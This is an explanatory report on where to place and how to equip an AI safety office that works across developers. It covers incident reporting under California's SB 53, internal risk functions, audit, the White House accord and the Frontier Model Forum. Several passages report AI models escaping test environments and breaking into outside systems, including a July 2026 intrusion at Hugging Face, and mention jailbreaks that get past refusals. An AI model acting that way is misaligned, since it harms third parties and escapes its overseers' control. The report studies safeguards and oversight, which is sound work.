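# Where to house an AI safety office that works across companies, and what to give it

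## What a cross-company AI safety office does

A cross-company AI safety office does safety work that involves two or more AI developers. The name is a working label, and few of these offices use it. Some are teams inside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Others are industry associations or government agencies. They exist because a weakness in one company's model may also appear in its rivals' models, and because a model that goes wrong can do damage on another company's computers.

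A cross-company AI safety office may do some or all of five tasks. It can pass safety findings from one company to another, receive formal incident reports, coordinate the response when an incident affects several organisations, test models from more than one developer, and write common standards. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government unit, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to write common standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

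### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the three terms in its title and compares them on four points. People in the field often use the terms interchangeably.

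| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping an authority aware of what is happening | Containing the harm and repairing it |
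| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the parties affected |

Information sharing lets each developer revise its safeguards using what a rival has learned. For example, testers at one developer might find a way of phrasing requests that gets past their model's refusals. They could describe it to their counterparts at five other companies, who could try it on their own models the same afternoon, even though nobody has been harmed and no law requires disclosure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) sets out the argument for such sharing in more detail. In a real case from April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about outsiders who train copycat models on the output of theirs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google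 unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The three companies had a commercial motive as well as a safety one, so the case is weak evidence of how freely they would share a finding that embarrassed them.

Incident reporting starts with a defined event. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, changes the settings of a hospital's pharmacy system and a patient receives the wrong dose. Once the developer discovers the cause, it must by law send a formal notice to a state agency within a fixed number of days. The agency doesn't have to give the developer anything in return.

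In the same invented case, incident response is what people do that Monday. Engineers cut off the agent's access, and hospital staff check every dose since the weekend. A coordinator calls two other developers to ask whether their agents use the same faulty software.

The boundary between sharing and reporting causes the most trouble for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends voluntary channels for them, arguing that too many minor reports would obscure the serious ones. It also warns that companies will hold back from a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum has an interest here because its members include companies that would have to file the reports, and a narrow definition of a reportable incident spares them work and exposure. Still, the incentive to hold back is plausible, and it is a reason for caution about making one office responsible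 for both sharing and mandatory reporting. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum told a government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, hosted the workshop. In *AI Incident Management*, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a further division, by type of incident. In some incidents an attacker compromises an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data, while in others the AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. Cybersecurity teams already have procedures for intrusions, which NIST planned to update to cover attacks on AI. It planned separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, but these were not finished in May 2026, so an office coordinating the response to a malfunction could not yet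 use them.

### Receiving a report and acting on it

The Forum warns in its brief that setting up a way to receive reports does not create the capacity to act on them. California is the best example of this in practice. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), receives reports of what the law calls critical safety incidents. Developers and members of the public file them through a confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

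The section of the law that governs the reports, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review developers' reports. It may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary without names. The section sets no deadline for Cal OES's review and gives it no power to order a developer to do anything.

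An incident in July 2026 shows how little such a report can do for the company that receives it. Around the weekend of 11 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, with the usual safeguards removed, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published an account of the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not name its own models as the source until 21 July, a delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the July 11 weekend hack*.

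SB 53's reporting rule probably did not apply to this break-in. The law covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold to cover more break-ins of this kind. Even if the rule had applied, OpenAI could have met the 15-day deadline without telling Hugging Face anything during those ten days, because the report would have gone to the state. Hugging Face needed someone to work out whose models these were and tell its security staff. An office with standing contacts at several developers could plausibly do this incident-response work faster than a victim working alone.

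The state eventually acted through a different office when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A lawsuit may change how a company behaves later, but it cannot contain an incident in progress. In November 2026 the governor released recommendations that would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The duty to report incidents became law in 2025, but the power to order a shutdown was still a proposal at the end of 2026.

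Legal power would not be enough either, because somebody has to read each report, judge how serious it is and know whom to call. The Forum says this requires designated staff, written procedures and escalation routes that have been tested in advance, and it argues that governments should build these up at the same time as they impose reporting duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, identifies how California should sort the reports it receives as one of the open design choices. People able to respond to a report are scarcer than places to send one. *AI Incident Database*, a talk at the NIST workshop, put the number of bodies already involved in incident reporting at about 23.

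### Policy units and operational units

The difference between receiving information and acting on it is partly the difference between a policy unit and an operational unit. A policy unit negotiates and produces advice, positions and guidance. An operational unit has a duty to act on particular cases, often against a deadline, such as testing a model before Thursday or responding to a report of an agent that is still running.

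Operational work is scheduled and staffed differently from policy work. Policy staff work to the dates of hearings, consultations and summits, and can often get an extension. Operations staff have to respond when an incident happens, so they need a rota, a deputy for everyone on it, and authority to decide without waiting for a round of comments. Policy units hire lawyers, researchers and negotiators, while operational teams need investigators, engineers who can read a system's logs, and duty officers who have rehearsed what to do.

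Mistakes also have different consequences. Several other people usually read a weak memo before it affects anyone, whereas a warning left unread over a weekend can lead to harm by Monday. Policy errors can still be serious. If the critics of SB 53's threshold are right, a few words of drafting kept a whole class of break-ins out of the state's reporting system. Errors of that sort take a long time to notice and correct.

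Of the five tasks, writing common standards is closest to policy work, while receiving reports, coordinating a response and testing models are operational. Information sharing involves both, because negotiating the terms of an exchange is policy work, while getting an urgent warning to the right engineer is operational. A single decision can move a body from policy work into operations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not settled whether their planned standards body would assess models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If it does, it will need laboratories, secure access to unreleased models and staff who can work to release deadlines.

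According to Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), one chief deputy director oversees the agency's operations and another oversees policy and administration. Both assist a director whom the governor appoints. This example from one experienced emergency agency does not prove that separating the two kinds of work works better than combining them.

### Three possible homes

A cross-company AI safety office can sit inside a developer, in an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, or in government, as CAISI and Cal OES do. Its placement also includes its department and who it reports to. Two offices in the same company can differ greatly if one reports to the head of public affairs and the other to the board.

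The three lines model is the usual way to describe how risk work is divided within a company, and it is especially common in finance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains it clearly. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are ultimately responsible for its risks. In an AI company, these would be the teams that train and release models. The second line is specialists who help the first line manage risk and also challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board of directors, so that the managers under examination cannot edit the findings. Outside auditors and government supervisors are further removed from the work than any of the three lines.

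The model is meant to solve a practical problem. Legal, security and compliance teams each handle part of the risk work, so they duplicate some of it and leave other parts uncovered. Schuett begins an earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), by observing that it is not always clear who in an AI company is responsible for managing risk. The model has critics, but most listed companies use it. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 follows a similar pattern, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

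The three-lines model is hard to apply to a cross-company office because it describes one company at a time. An office that sends warnings to rival developers is doing operational or advisory work, which puts it in the first or second line. If it also audits whether the warnings went out on time, it is auditing its own work. An office between companies, or one in government, is outside all three lines and depends on someone within them to respond when it contacts them.

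Anyone who sets up such an office has to decide where it sits, what it may do, how much to spend on it and who staffs it. These decisions constrain one another. For instance, the power to demand information within hours is of little use if the office can't pay to keep qualified people on duty.

### The limits of the evidence

There is no known controlled comparison of where to house such an office. A comparison would require many similar offices, with some in each type of placement, and a way to count the incidents each one prevented or contained. The existing offices are too few and too new for that. Evidence is also limited on the narrower question of whether internal audit helps. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but he knew of no investigation of its benefits and limits at frontier developers. These associations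 may also exist because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

This report has to rely on several weaker kinds of evidence. Statutes, agreements and organisation charts establish what an office may do, but not whether it does it well. Bodies also report their own results. The Forum calls the first year of its sharing agreement promising and says it led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no figures or specific cases. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had already said in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. Case histories such as the Hugging Face break-in are more informative about what goes wrong, but they come to light because something failed, and a warning that worked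 may leave no public record.

California's SB 53 will probably add to the record. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see it as a way to gather evidence while governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting leaves people exposed. But the yearly summaries from Cal OES will be anonymous and aggregated, so outsiders will learn more about the pattern of incidents than about how well the office handled any one of them.

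Offices with comparable duties have the longest records in nuclear power, aviation, finance, offshore drilling and public health, where they have worked for decades and investigators have publicly analyzed their failures. Those cases can show how an office loses its independence or misses a warning. They are less useful for judging how fast an AI safety office should work and how to staff it, because a reactor or an airliner stays in service for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its leading model within months.

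## Placement inside a developer

A frontier developer that wants its own cross-company safety office could house it in one of five main departments: policy or public affairs, safety research, security, legal and compliance, or a central risk function, which coordinates all of the company's risk work and has access to the board. The choice affects what information the office receives, whom it can instruct and how long a warning takes to get outside the company. Developers publish little about their internal reporting lines, so any comparison must rely mostly on how such departments work in large companies.

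### Five departments

| Department | Information that reaches the office | Whom it can instruct | Its superior's conflict | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or public affairs | News from governments and rivals' policy teams; test results in summary | Its own staff | Defending the company's reputation and its position on bills | Days to weeks |
| Safety research | Test results and failed safeguards, often before anyone else | Researchers; product teams only by persuasion | Needs models and computing power from executives it may have to contradict | Hours to check a finding, longer to get permission to share it |
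| Security | Alerts, logs, and tips from other companies' security teams | Engineers, during an incident | Protecting the company's own secrets and systems | Minutes to hours, day or night |
| Legal and compliance | Events that may trigger a legal duty; contracts and complaints | Can block a message or make staff keep records | Limiting liability | Fast when a legal deadline applies, otherwise slow |
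| Central risk function | Reports from every other department, second-hand | Depends on its written authority; can go to the board | Release dates, if its head answers only to the chief executive | Hours if it may act alone, days if a committee must agree |

Public affairs staff usually know their counterparts at rival developers from hearings and from negotiating common positions. But they learn about a failed safeguard late, after someone in research has summarised it. Their superior also has to defend the company while legislators draft rules for it, and so has a reason to soften a warning or delay it until after a vote. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how those companies behaved commercially and in debates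 over legislation. This is a reason to leave the decision about warnings with someone else, though it doesn't prove that a public affairs department would withhold one.

Safety researchers often find the failure themselves, and they can tell whether it is real. In its answers to the index's company survey, OpenAI lists projects that include dangerous-capability evaluations, alignment evaluations, and safety oversight and control. But safety researchers usually lack authority over the product. Schuett describes a divide between product and safety teams at some developers. He also notes that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. An office in this department would hear about faults early but might have to argue with colleagues about how serious the faults are.

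Security teams have people on duty at night and the authority to cut off access. They may also have the best data. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it runs a monitoring system across its standard internal coding agents. The system reviews each agent's full conversation history and raises an alert when an action may conflict with what the user intended or break the company's security or compliance rules. But security teams are used to secrecy, which protects the company's own systems and makes it feel unnatural to call a competitor early. Security procedures also assume an intruder, so a model that misbehaves without one may not count as a security incident.

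Lawyers and compliance staff know which events the company must report and by when. They can stop a disclosure, but they usually can't make an engineer fix anything. A written warning to a rival is also a record of when the company knew about a fault, and lawyers have had more reason to consider who might later read such a record since California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The company needs their advice, if only because of competition law, but it could send each warning unless a lawyer objects within, say, two hours.

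A central risk function would have the widest view of the company, provided the other departments send it their reports. Because its information arrives second-hand, it needs a few people who can interpret test results themselves. Its independence depends on whom it reports to. If the head of risk answers only to a chief executive who wants the model released by the end of the month, the office has the same conflict of interest as the product team. A reporting line to the board lets the head of risk raise concerns with someone other than the chief executive.

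### One warning, three routes

Suppose that on a Thursday afternoon a researcher at company A finds that one of the company's safeguards fails, and that company B's public model fails in the same way. Nobody has exploited the fault yet. The timings below are invented, but the steps are typical of a large company.

If the office sits in public affairs, the researcher writes a summary and a policy manager reads it on Friday. The manager knows B's head of policy well and could call her at once. But he can't judge the finding himself, so he asks research to confirm it, security to say whether it is safe to send, and legal to approve the wording. He has no authority to hurry any of them. On Monday his superior points out that the company is testifying about safeguards on Wednesday and asks whether the call could wait until Thursday. The warning takes a week to reach B's head of policy, who then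 has to find an engineer who understands it.

If the office is in security, the duty officer sees the finding on Thursday evening. She orders a temporary restriction on A's model and calls the duty officer at B, whose number she has from an earlier incident. B's engineers can reproduce the fault before midnight. This is the best of the three outcomes, but it depends on two judgments that could easily go the other way. She might decide the fault is a matter for the research team, because nobody has broken into anything. Or she might keep quiet until A has a permanent fix, which could take three weeks, because any description of the fault would also help someone attack A's model.

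A central risk office gets the report on Thursday evening because company rules require every team to file one. If the head of the office has written authority to warn another developer without the chief executive's approval, and must tell the board's risk committee afterwards, she can ask a researcher to confirm the result overnight and have security deliver the warning on Friday morning. An executive who wants to delay the warning until after a product launch must make the case to the board. Without written authority, the head of the office has to wait for a management committee that meets on Wednesdays, which is hardly faster than going through public affairs.

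A sensible arrangement would probably divide the work among several teams. Security would send and receive urgent warnings, because it is staffed around the clock, and research would check them. The central risk function would be responsible for the rule on when to warn, and would record when the company learned of each problem and when it told others. Public affairs would still be useful beforehand, for negotiating with B over who calls whom and what each side may do with the information. This arrangement is reasoned from an example, and no developer has published results that would test it.

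### What developers have now

A central risk function is the placement that developers are least likely to have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is a developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. No company had a central function that coordinated all of its AI risk work. The chip maker Nvidia came closest, scoring 50% on this criterion for having teams with the authority to intervene. The South Korean company Naver scored 25% and the coding start-up Magic 10%. The other nine scored zero, including all five companies below.

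| Company | Risk governance overall | Central risk function | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

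The median company scored 20% for risk governance. A company that copied the best practices among the twelve would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks, and companies could close much of it by adopting what others already do. These figures measure what companies have written down. A developer could have a good risk team that its framework doesn't mention, or a well-described committee that rarely meets. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks since the study.

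OpenAI's main internal body is its Safety Advisory Group. It receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership. The leadership can decide without the group, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove that power. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. A cross-company office attached to the advisory group would therefore see the right documents and have a possible route to the board, but it could not compel a product team to act.

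Anthropic gives more authority to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions. The officer also oversees how the company carries out its framework, including whether the work has enough resources. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and the company promised that complaints about the officer could go to the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them. The difference matters for a cross-company office because an officer who approved a model's release has a reason to doubt a report that the release was a mistake, and might hesitate to describe the mistake to a competitor. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that can elect some directors and receives reports on capabilities and safeguards.

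Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear what they can decide. The index's reviewers could not identify an internal body able to halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Microsoft's framework received the highest score for risk ownership, 75%, because it assigns risk decisions to named senior executives. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework doesn't clearly define the job. At Meta, a leadership team makes the decisions and consults outside experts "where relevant". Reviewers found that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions. Meta told the index's reviewers that its technical safety work belongs to two teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and the other for AI security.

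All of these bodies exist to judge their own company's models, so warning a rival would be an extra duty. Even telling a government is optional at some companies. In the index's survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority when a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind replied to the same question that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft appears to share considerable detail about its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, so its framework is the one among the five that most clearly provides for exchange with other developers.

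The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C minus and Meta a D plus. It did not grade Microsoft. This part of the index covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, and its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the White House accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both scored at or near zero on some later stages of the process, such as standards for investigating a complaint. This is a practical weakness for a cross-company office, because if a manager suppresses a warning meant for another developer, the researcher who found the fault needs someone to tell.

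Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A company with such a condition will want to know what its competitors are doing. A safety office inside it could end up passing on what it learns from contacts at other developers, and those contacts would then have good reason to tell the office less.

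Management can also close an internal office whenever it likes. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AI that matches people at most tasks. When its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, OpenAI distributed the team among other departments. Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for such AI. Some of the work went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026, calling the change routine reorganisation. Critics saw a pattern, as OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

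The company's explanation and the critics' reading could both be true. Staff who move to other teams may keep doing the same work, and a fast-growing company reorganises often. But a cross-company office depends on people elsewhere knowing whom to call, and those contacts are easy to lose in a reorganisation. A developer could protect the office by requiring the board's consent to close it or reassign its head.

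### Internal audit

Internal audit, the third line, would be the wrong place for a cross-company office because it would be checking its own warnings. But internal audit could check whether an office elsewhere in the company works. Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit.

Schuett's main reason for internal audit is that developers' risk management may not work and nobody inside has the job of finding out. A company might never test for a dangerous ability, or it might run a laboratory test that predicts little about how the model behaves in use. It might also follow its safety framework only superficially, since finding that the safeguards are inadequate could force an expensive pause. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, interview those staff and read the documents. Schuett suggests that they also talk to industry bodies such as the Frontier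 Model Forum to learn which tests other developers run. Comparing those tests with the company's own would make gaps easier to see, and would give internal audit a modest cross-company role.

Schuett next argues that internal audit could help the board, whose non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. He concedes that it is hard to know what an audit team would have changed. Finally, internal auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers. They are independent of management but inside the company,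 so an employee could describe a dangerous model to them without making sensitive details public.

Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and can delay releases by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, which is one reason to have outside auditors as well. The benefits also depend on who does the auditing, and few candidates understand both auditing and advanced AI. When he wrote, auditors had no established method for examining a frontier developer. He thinks these problems are a reason to set up the audit function carefully, but don't outweigh its benefits. That seems right for a company with hundreds of millions of users, although the evidence for the benefits comes from other industries.

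Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked through the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They drew on auditing standards and on experience in banking and other sectors, because frontier developers had little experience of internal audit to study.

Gomez and colleagues compare employees with outside firms as auditors. Employees know the company and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to secrets the developer may not want to share, and it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture offers the best balance, with an employee as head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can change over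 time. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, moved to a mixed one and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

The paper then sorts the information that auditors might need into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to work. Procedural information covers written procedures and system documentation. Operational information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and shows what people do under pressure. Technical information includes logs, test results and the model itself, and is the most dangerous to leak. An auditor with only the first two types can judge whether a control is well designed but can't tell whether anyone uses it. The paper cites the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax as a warning. The company had risk registers and incident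 policies but still failed to patch known weaknesses that attackers then exploited.

To an auditor of a cross-company office, the most important information is operational, such as when the researcher reported the fault, when the office called the other developer and who asked for a delay. An organisation chart doesn't include this information, and little of it requires access to the model. When auditors do need technical material, a developer can limit the risk. For example, OpenAI let the evaluator Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, for a fixed period and at a restricted rate.

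The usual standard is to audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk ones every one to two years and the rest every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about 110 days apart, so a yearly audit could fall three releases behind. They recommend keeping the yearly cycle as a baseline and auditing the riskiest areas every three or six months after a serious incident. They also suggest a short review of six to eight weeks for surprises, and continuous automated checks for logs and access controls. The main argument against auditing everything quarterly is that more frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from their own work. Even the short review is far too slow to help during an incident, but it could help afterwards in finding out why a warning took a week.

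European rules encourage the same approach. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with parts of the AI Act. Under its Commitment 8, signatories must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, as Gomez and colleagues explain. The developer may choose employees or outsiders to make the assessment. Under the same commitment, the people responsible should have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A company could use this commitment to justify funding a central risk function, and could make that function responsible for warning others.

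### The White House accord

American developers have made a similar promise that is not backed by law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Microsoft did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine connects the accord's language on hacking to incidents that signatories had already disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

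The accord consists of four layers of controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that it had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and the White House announced the first ones.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What counts as the minimum |
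| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Its department, size and powers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, independence, methods, publication, and a date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | How it should operate and what it must do about a serious finding |

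The internal team is the layer closest to a cross-company office, and its job has already become less clear. In the September text, the team checks whether the company's monitoring works, but in the December statement, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A team that monitors the models is doing first- or second-line work, and if it also checks the monitoring, it is auditing its own work. A developer could avoid this problem by giving the two jobs to different people, but the accord doesn't require it to.

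For the external auditor, the missing details matter more than the deadline. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract with a firm of its choice. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what the accord leaves out: who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors also have no date by which they must finish. The board committee has the least firm deadline, since the companies will only "aim" for it to meet by the end of January. The companies had just four weeks from the December meeting to form the internal team, which favours renaming an existing group over building a new one.

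Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Officials and critics disagree about who should see the auditors' findings. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Khanna's version would do more for other developers, because an agency that read all six companies' audits could notice a weakness that several of them share, while a board would see only its own company's report.

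The incidents behind the accord involved other organisations' computers, but its four layers all operate within individual companies, and none requires a signatory to warn another about a fault they share. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that they have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so for now each company's auditor may measure something different.

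## A body between companies

The accord leaves each company in charge of checking its own models. A body between companies could hear from several developers at once, and no single chief executive could close it. But it couldn't give orders to any company's engineers, and it would rely on its members for money and information. The Frontier Model Forum has worked this way since 2023. In September 2026, three of its members were planning a second, more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

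### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such bodies serve their members' common interests and may lobby, though the Forum says that it does not lobby and that its work benefits the public. Members' fees fund it, and its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under a board of members' representatives.

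The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 lists three requirements for joining. A company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a record of safety work (documents, review processes and research), and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it beats, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company can therefore qualify with a model that is some way behind the current best.

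The definition is broad, but the membership is still narrow. Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord but do not belong to the Forum. Nor does Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in. The Chinese company Moonshot would probably pass the capability test, since *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its Kimi K3 model almost equalled the best American models in July 2026. A warning shared among six American companies will not reach a seventh developer whose model has the same fault. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

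The annual report lists the members' representatives on the board.

| Member | Representative's post |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
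| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six work in policy or public affairs, and Microsoft's representative is in charge of responsible AI. The Amazon representative's kind of work is unclear from the title. Nobody on the list has the title of head of security or head of safety research.

The Forum presents the exchange itself as technical work that draws on its members' technical and operational expertise. The material it describes fits that account, since collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) are useful mainly to engineers. Policy staff can still sit on the board, because a board doesn't have to handle warnings. They are well suited to negotiating an agreement among rivals, and engineers can then use that agreement without involving them.

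Who sits on the board matters more when the exchange goes wrong. If a member company withholds a finding, the executive director can complain to its representative, who may also have to defend the company in Washington. The board presumably also has a say in how far the exchange expands, and a head of security might push for more expansion than a head of public affairs would.

### The sharing agreement

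The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information covered by the agreement its members signed in March 2025. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or tampering with its training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share who is behind an attack and how it works. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

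In the example of the three routes, the safeguard that fails in two companies' models is plainly a vulnerability. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to categorize. The hacking ability of OpenAI's models was a capability of concern, so the agreement would probably have let OpenAI describe it to the other five members. But the damage was on the servers of a company outside the agreement, and none of the categories clearly covers telling a victim what happened.

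It is also unclear what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum says that its arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but its public descriptions of the agreement do not list the permitted uses. A company must surely be allowed to fix its own model, but an outsider can't tell whether it may also warn a customer who runs the faulty model or pass the finding to a government. The Forum has also not described a rule against using a rival's weakness in a sales pitch, though members would hardly share anything without one. An engineer who receives a warning at night needs written answers to these questions.

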